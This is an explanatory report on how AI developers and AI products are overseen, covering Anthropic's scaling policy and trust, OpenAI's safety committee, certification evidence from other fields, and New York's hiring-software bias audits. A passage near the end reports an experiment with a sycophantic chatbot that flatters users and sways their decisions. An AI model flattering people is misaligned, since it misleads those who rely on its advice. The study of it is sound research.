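The research threshold takes so much judgement to apply that two well-informed people could disagree about the same data. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if the pace of AI progress doubled (two years' progress in one), the automation of research was plausibly a major cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year,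 for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic only has to expect such a pace, not observe it. But the threshold is not met if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board, only after approving the report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

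Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

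Anthropic still promises to delay if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and clearly no competitor is close behind. In the second, all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The argument about competitors is serious, but every developer can make it about the others. It also makes Anthropic's duty to delay depend partly on its own opinion of rival companies.

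The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 and published a list of changes with each, so outsiders can follow the changes, though they can't block them. In April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Other staff with that clearance now get a version with minimal redactions.

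Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, the company commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures, but not on whether its decisions were good. The policy doesn't specify who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer, which is a notable gap because the officer may have to object to the chief executive's plans.

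OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI made that judgement itself. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disputed report from the same summer that the company had disbanded its preparedness team.

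### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic's managers and investors from putting profit ahead of the company's public mission. It has five seats, and its members hold no equity in the company and don't share in its profits, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. It now has that power. Apart from its role in approving some risk reports, it can influence a release mainly by choosing directors who are willing to oppose management. That could change the company's direction over months, but would be little help just before a launch.

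Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes another source of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, this share is voted the same way as the public shareholders' shares. It lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

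The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. Together that is roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's other figures. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control.

This protects the founders from investors who want faster growth and less caution. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales and that several of its suppliers were among the buyers, so the protection could matter. But the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and its president, so the share strengthens managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

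A majority of board seats also isn't always a majority of directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), lists seven seats on 7 October, before the share sale. The trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six directors then serving. The vacancy left the trust without a working majority, since the chief executive could break a tie.

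The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so it is unclear how easily anyone could abolish the trust. According to loops, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company's certificate of incorporation doesn't let shareholders convert the trust's special share without the trust's consent, so loops infers that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that took 75% of all votes, for illustration, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9%, or about half of the ordinary votes, and their own ordinary shares would count towards that.

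Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be well placed to judge whether managers are honest with them, but would probably need help assessing the quality of a safety test.

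### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation oversees the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Public benefit corporations, which include Anthropic, have a public purpose in their charters as well as the aim of making a profit. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published at the time, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

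The committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, according to a Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

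The committee has more direct power over a release than Anthropic's trust, and Christiano has more technical knowledge of AI safety than most directors. But the committee belongs to a foundation whose board had almost the same members as the company's board at the time of the restructuring. Directors who sit on both boards and have just approved a business plan for the company may be reluctant to let the foundation's committee disrupt it.

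| Body | Can it stop a release? | Who chooses its members? | What information does it get? | Who can change or abolish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | It bars restricted uses and reviews sensitive ones | Management | Teams must report sensitive uses | Management |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, jointly with the chief executive | The policy doesn't specify | Complete risk reports and internal feedback | The board, after consulting the trust |
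| Anthropic's trust | Sometimes, by refusing to approve a risk report; otherwise through directors | The trustees | Risk reports and regular briefings | Depends on an unpublished agreement |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | The foundation's board | It can review safety practices | The foundation's board, within Delaware's terms |

### The hiring tool, from proposal to release

A frontier safety policy wouldn't apply to the CV-ranking tool, which could treat thousands of people unfairly without causing a catastrophe. A system like Microsoft's would cover it, because a job is a life opportunity. The rest of this example is invented and assumes the hiring vendor has set up a smaller version of Microsoft's system.

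In January a product manager proposes the tool and fills in the questionnaire. The case goes to the responsible AI office if she writes that the tool "helps recruiters decide whom to interview", but it may not if she writes that it "sorts documents". The office therefore also compares the questionnaires with the company's list of products in development. A reviewer asks her for an impact assessment and a test plan. They agree that the shares of men and women in the top half of the ranking may differ by at most three percentage points.

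In March the engineers test the tool on 4,000 CVs, half from men and half from women. The tool ranks 54% of the men and 46% of the women in the top half, a gap of eight points. The reviewer objects, but the sales team has promised the tool to a retailer for April.

If the reviewer can only advise, the product manager can note the objection and release the tool on time. If the reviewer can block the release, the product manager appeals to a committee of executives, one of whom runs sales. The committee could still overrule the reviewer, so the vendor requires it to give written reasons for doing so. The reviewer sends these directly to the board, so directors hear about the objection from the person who made it. Knowing this, the committee agrees to wait six weeks, and the engineers reduce the gap to two points.

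The vendor releases the tool to one retailer in May and asks the retailer to record which candidates its recruiters phone. Before the certification body's visit, due in November, the records show recruiters phoning only the top ten, mostly men, and the reviewer gets the engineers to show candidates in broad groups instead of in exact order.

### The case for and against internal bodies

The reviewer in this example acted early and knew the product well enough to suggest a remedy. Microsoft describes a real case of the same kind. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, its developers tested it with the safety filters off and then added filters in stages. They noticed that it might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filters stricter, although this also blocked some harmless pictures. An outsider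 with access only to the finished product could not have tested the model without its filters.

Employees can also object sooner than outside reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers may receive a risk report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments may well arrive after the company has made its decision, while an employee can object the same afternoon. OpenAI is trying to give outsiders some of the access that employees have. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations have begun evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company.

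The main objection to internal review is that reviewers depend on the people they may need to oppose. Managers decide reviewers' pay, promotions and budgets, and a reviewer who has delayed three launches may hesitate to delay a fourth. Rules can reduce this pressure. Anthropic, for example, promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But rules can't stop reviewers from caring whether their colleagues like working with them.

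Bodies above management have a related problem, in that their formal powers may not be enough when investors or managers resist. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about "mission guardians" who can overrule a company's investors. It counts only three companies that have ever had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of these arrangements ended in "spectacular failure" and another "already melted down once". These cases suggest that formal powers may be insufficient, but three are too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail.

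These weaknesses limit how many of the four questions a company's documents can answer. The documents are most useful for showing whether a rule exists. Anthropic's policy, for example, specifies exactly who must approve a risk report and when. They give less complete evidence of whether a company follows its rules. Microsoft's 450 sensitive-use cases are evidence that teams submit products for review, but not that the reviews are thorough. As for whether systems behave as claimed, Microsoft says its staff examined more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, the next version of its image generator, and found very few that might be harmful, but Microsoft both chose the test and judged the results.

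The documents give the least information about what happens to the people affected. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Those reports came from people who had noticed a problem, many of them probably security researchers. A job candidate ranked 300th by a hiring tool would not know there was anything to report.

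## Experiments and long records: auditors, website seals and consumer labels

A company's own documents aren't enough to show whether a check changes what the company does. One way to find out is to change the check for some randomly chosen firms and compare them with the rest. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI certificate, so the best evidence comes from factory pollution, online shopping and quality management. Experiments on AI labels measure how people react to a label, not what firms do to earn one.

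### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, as an AI vendor does when it wants a certificate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested an alternative.

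About half the factories, chosen at random, carried on as before. Each factory in the other half received a randomly assigned auditor. These auditors all earned the same fee, paid from a common pool and high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched the engineers' readings.

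Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a typical factory cleaner than about 58% of factories under the old arrangement, instead of 50%.

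The auditors apparently already knew how to measure soot, since some of the same firms worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one. The pollution limits stayed the same, but a factory could no longer count on a false report to hide a violation. In the earlier example of the faking vendor, this is like making the vendor much less likely to pass the audit while keeping the existing penalty.

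The trial is therefore the best available evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. It is less helpful for deciding exactly what to change, because the factories got all the changes together. If most of the effect came from the repeat measurements, an AI scheme could let vendors keep choosing their auditors and recheck some of the audits. But rechecks alone would fall short of the trial's results if the common pool mattered more.

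Two other differences make the result harder to apply to AI certification. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, whereas a vendor that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit loses only a voluntary certificate. Pollution limits are also numerical, so an engineer with the right equipment can show that an auditor's reading was false. Whether a vendor's risk assessment is adequate is a matter of judgement, so a second auditor's disagreement doesn't prove that the first was dishonest.

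Some parts of an AI audit, however, can be checked again, as a chimney reading can. A second auditor could ask the hiring vendor for the check reports on its training runs and see whether they existed on the dates the first auditor recorded. For a product certificate, a second tester could rerun a sample of the tests. Accreditation authorities already sit in on some audits, but an auditor who knows that an assessor is in the room will presumably take more care than usual, whereas the engineers in Gujarat came back after the auditor had left.

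### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it (5.4% versus 2.5%).

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman measured trustworthiness using results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites, largely with automated programs. The programs downloaded software from each site and checked it for spyware. They also entered a different email address into each site's forms, so testers could trace any later spam to the site responsible. Edelman matched these results with TRUSTe's list of certified sites. The method comes close to answering the third of the four questions, whether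 a system behaves as claimed, because it relied on what sites did to a visitor rather than what their privacy policies promised.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people one would least like to accept it. For example, people who expect to be ill have the most reason to buy health insurance. Similarly, a site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses could gain a lot from a privacy seal, while a well-known shop gains little because customers already trust it. If the certifier checks little, the seal costs both about the same, so it lacks the cost difference that makes a signal informative in Spence's model. TRUSTe also earned a fee for each certificate it issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

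The difference remained when Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites. This excluded simple sites, such as a village club's page with a map and a phone number, which have no seal and can't send spam, and so could have skewed the first comparison. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme would err the other way. It also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third was on its customer list by mistake.

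The reply has some merit, because a site whose privacy policy allowed it to share addresses could deserve its certificate even if its visitors received a lot of unwanted email. But a visitor who saw the seal was unlikely to make that distinction. Edelman's view that the checks were lax also gained support in 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

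The seal was also nearly useless as a warning, because about 946 of every 1,000 certified sites were harmless.

BBBOnline, a competing programme with somewhat tougher requirements, did better than TRUSTe, and Edelman judged its certificate to have positive, though limited, value. The TRUSTe record is therefore most worrying for AI certificates that are quick and cheap to get, such as one from an unaccredited body that mainly reads documents. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires more work and records, so it should deter more of the careless vendors, but nobody has yet matched a list of certified AI vendors with independent tests of their products. Edelman made this kind of comparison for websites using two existing datasets.

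### ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the selection problem

Selection can also make a certificate look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 50 careful hiring vendors and 50 careless ones. An independent fairness test would pass 90% of the careful vendors' tools and 50% of the careless vendors' tools. Now 40 careful vendors and 10 careless vendors get certified without changing anything. The test would pass 82% of the certified vendors' tools and 58% of the others. The certificate helps buyers choose from a better group, but the 24-point gap is entirely due to which vendors got certified.

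Studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the quality and environmental standards, lack the random assignment that would remove this problem. Researchers try to reduce it by comparing certified firms with similar uncertified ones, or by looking at how firms changed after certification.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others. The result held after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and record of legal compliance, and modelled the decision to seek certification. The title refers to the standard's weak arrangements for monitoring and punishing firms that don't follow it. So a management-system certificate can accompany a real improvement even when enforcement is mild. However,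 a statistical model can't rule out every other cause. For example, a new plant manager who cares about pollution might both apply for the certificate and fix the filters, and would have fixed them without it.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) matched ISO 9001-certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and those that did grew faster in sales, jobs and average pay than the uncertified survivors. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

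The certificate probably doesn't account for all of the growth. Companies often seek ISO 9001 because a large customer requires it, and a company that is about to win a large customer will probably grow. Matching can account for things researchers can observe, such as industry and size, but not for a pending contract. The injury result is more relevant to AI. ISO 9001 is meant to ensure consistent quality for customers, and its benefit to workers, for whom it wasn't designed, was small. Job candidates are in a similar position when a vendor's management system concentrates on what the retailer wants.

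Other researchers found that some certified firms didn't follow the standard from day to day. Olivier Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adoption was often ceremonial, with procedures that had little to do with daily work. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), whose work Cihon and colleagues drew on for their remedies, surveyed firms in China certified to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. All had passed an audit, but they varied in how far they used the standard in practice. Firms followed it more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses.

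These findings are compatible with an average improvement. If half of all certified plants cut their emissions by 10% and the other half only file the paperwork, the average cut is 5%. That might satisfy a regulator, but a customer dealing with one supplier needs to know whether that supplier cut its emissions.

The evidence on daily use probably carries over fairly well to ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 and the same firms often audit it. Christmann and Taylor's findings also suggest that the vendor is more likely to follow the certified standard in practice if the retailer occasionally asks for a test report and makes clear that the contract depends on the results.

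The environmental benefits are harder to reproduce in AI. Pollution often consists of materials or fuel that a plant has paid for, so a manager who starts measuring waste may find that reducing it saves money. Better management may also reveal that a ranking tool marks down older applicants, but correcting the tool brings no similar saving, so the vendor needs another reason to do it.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

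Experiments on AI labels mostly ask members of the public to imagine using a system and then rate it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and sex. Each person chose one everyday use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one with higher stakes, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each system and how willing they were to use it. The researchers then showed them the Digital Trust Label and asked them to rate the two systems again, assuming both had earned it.

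| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The increases were small to medium, and people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. The design probably inflated the effect, because participants who rated a system, heard about a label and then rated the system again could guess what the researchers were interested in. No comparison group rated a system twice without seeing a label.

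In twelve longer interviews, the researchers asked whether each of the label's headings meant what people had expected. Eleven of the twelve said it did for "security", but only two did for "fair user interaction". The label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and one interviewee wanted it to.

Newer experiments avoid the problem of asking twice by showing different versions to different people. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job through an invented system called MyJob, and some of them saw a certification label. On a seven-point scale, a simple label raised people's intention to use such a system by 1.1 points in the first experiment, with 128 participants, and by 2.2 points in the second, with 232. The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and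 most participants were young people in Germany. In the third experiment, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, the increase was only about 0.6 points, even though the label was more detailed. Labels seem to reliably increase people's intention to use such systems, though the size of the increase varies too much between experiments to rely on.

In the third experiment, the researchers told people explicitly when a system had not received a label, which a vendor wouldn't advertise in a normal purchase. Some of the gap may therefore reflect suspicion of the unlabelled system. The researchers also found that people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. A small vendor with a fair tool and no money for an audit could lose customers this way even if its tool stayed the same.

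Other researchers found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. For *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second got an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a name Germans know from car inspections. A third got one with a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account. The fourth got a human adviser.

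| | AI, no information | AI, certified | AI, mathematically proven | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Belief that one understands the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

Neither trust nor the sum invested differed among the three AI advisers by more than chance could explain. But the samples were too small to rule out a useful effect on investment. Judging by the spread of the answers, a certificate could have had any effect from lowering the average investment by about €5,000 to raising it by about €10,000.

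People whose adviser came with a proof didn't trust it more, though they had good reason to. Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every possible input. It could guarantee, for example, that a cautious client never gets a risky portfolio. People did feel that they understood the proven adviser better, which could be a problem, since a person who wrongly thinks she understands a system may check it less.

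TÜV's name may have had so little effect because Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues, in their third experiment, told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the warning in the TÜV experiment cancelled the label's effect, that would be a problem for ISO/IEC 42001, because an accurate description of that certificate sounds a lot like the warning. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that the warning was responsible.

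### Who should issue the label

*A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) measured public approval of different kinds of AI certifier. It surveyed 404 people in the United Kingdom, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant heard about one kind of certifier and rated how much they approved of it for eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing and reading medical scans. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for government, 4.47 for charities and other non-governmental organisations, 4.19 for commercial auditors and 4.17 for companies certifying themselves.

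Participants had no clear preference between a commercial auditor and a company's own declaration, although third-party certification depends on the difference between the two. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not have understood this difference, or may distrust anyone who certifies for profit. Government certification scored significantly higher than both in health and public safety, but not in finance or social services. Blösser and Weihrauch had chosen Britain as a hard test for government certification because trust in government was low there by European standards.

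The experiment measured approval of certifiers, so it doesn't show whether a government label would increase software sales. It suggests that a certificate from a private firm is at a disadvantage with the public. Professional buyers, for whom most AI certificates are meant, may see things differently.

### Whether the trust is deserved

MyJob and the robo-adviser are fictional, so participants who trusted them more because of a label were neither right nor wrong. A label that raised everyone's trust by ten points would be helpful on good systems and harmful on bad ones. Experimenters can't distinguish the two with a questionnaire about an imaginary system. They have to let people use systems that vary in quality.

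*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), an experiment by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, found that certificates raised users' expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee, according to RC Trust (2026), the German research centre that presented the work. The following details come from a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, also titled *Certified But Imperfect*. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one that performed just as badly.

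That is mildly reassuring for products people use often and can judge for themselves. A lab worker who sees the AI misidentify three samples will stop believing the certificate. But a rejected job candidate sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with, and even the retailer would need months of records to notice a bias. The first impression a certificate creates of a hiring tool could therefore last a long time.

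Erlei and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated market complete and truthful information about every AI system. In that version, nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants avoided the bad ones, but they delegated only about 58% of the tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned around 20% less than if they had delegated every task to a good system. So people can also trust a system too little even when they have excellent information about it, and a label that persuaded these participants to rely more on the good systems would have raised their earnings.

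What people say about a system can also differ from how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a warning that the chatbot tended to agree with its users, and others saw a stronger warning that also described the effects of this tendency. Both warnings lowered people's trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. A warning is the opposite of a certificate, but the gap between ratings and behaviour is a reason to be careful with the label experiments that measure only questionnaire answers.

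Labels that report measured results have a longer record outside AI. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' kitchen practices and moved customers towards cleaner restaurants. Public report cards for healthcare providers also changed what providers and patients did, but some providers improved their scores by being more selective about whom they treated. An AI vendor graded on how many older applicants get interviews could similarly improve its grade by declining to sell to retailers whose recruiters rarely interview older applicants.

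## Audits in use: New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish the results of bias audits for some of their hiring software. The law is the best field test of AI auditing so far because it is compulsory, most of the published figures come from real job applicants, anyone can read them, and three outside groups have checked how well the system works. But unlike the Gujarat experiment, it was not set up with a comparison group, and nobody has established whether hiring in the city became any fairer.

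*Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The EU's rules for hiring systems put most of the work on the provider rather than the employer.

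A bias audit produces numbers but no certificate, because the law sets no pass mark. According to the city's guidance, this law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city doesn't approve auditors, so the system has no equivalent of accreditation. An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, just as the Gujarat factories chose theirs under the old arrangement.

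### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is 0.98. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability, so a tool could score older applicants lower and the audit might not show it.

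American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to suspect discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes this "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb that employers have strong reasons to satisfy, even though Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. The rule is fairly lenient. The reviewer at the hiring vendor objected when the tool ranked 54% of men and 46% of women in the top half, but that ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the rule.

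Ratios for small groups can depend on a single person. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

For a tool that scores or ranks people, like the hiring vendor's, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group above it. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to the retailer, and the tool puts 25 of each in the top half, so the impact ratio is 1. If the recruiters phone only the top ten applicants, and eight of those are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women get a call. The law doesn't require a ratio based on calls, which would be 0.25.

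### How pooling can hide a gap

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose there are two.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 |
| Pooled | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 1 |

The gap at employer A disappears because employer B rejects 90% of its applicants and has three times as many male applicants as female ones, which lowers the men's combined selection rate more than the women's. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects half of its 100 male applicants and half of its 20 female applicants, while another selects a tenth of its 100 male applicants and a tenth of its 300 female applicants. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate,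 but the women's combined selection rate is only 0.42 times the men's.

The rules let an employer rely on pooled data only if it gave the auditor the records from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before. Employer A could therefore hand over the records of its 200 applicants and publish a ratio of 1. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so employer A could be recruiting accountants and employer B security guards. The rules also allow, but don't require, the auditor to publish separate figures for each employer.

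If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the employer can use test data instead. The city lets the auditor decide how many records are enough and sets no requirements for the test data, except that the summary must explain where it came from.

### Why a missing report proves little

To learn what an ordinary job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for bias audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report.

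The researchers say nobody can know how many of the employers for which they found no report, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. They call the problem "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report, only some of which would be breaches.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Would it be a breach? |
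|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
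| It published the material somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

Much of this uncertainty arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retailer could tell its recruiters to give the ranking the same weight as work experience, and the tool would fall outside the law. A competitor that gave the same ranking slightly more weight would need an audit, but a candidate who applied to both could not see the difference.

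When the researchers wrote to employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some probably use no AI in hiring. Others may have interpreted the rules in their own favor, and neither the researchers nor the candidates could challenge that interpretation.

Job seekers can't treat a missing audit as a bad sign, because an employer with a poor result can choose not to publish it and look just like an employer that doesn't use hiring software.

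An employer may also have good reason not to publish its audit results. Rejected applicants can sue for discrimination, as they have over Workday's hiring software, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help them. Suppose an employer's lawyers think that publishing would add a 20% chance of losing $2 million in court, an expected cost of $400,000. The city's fines reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Withholding the report would then cost more only if the employer had more than a 73% chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year.

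The published results are consistent with this kind of selection. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish the results. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions. This doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but it would be unwise to treat the published ratios as typical of hiring software.

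### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the audit reports in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours searching for every report published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for tougher audits, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

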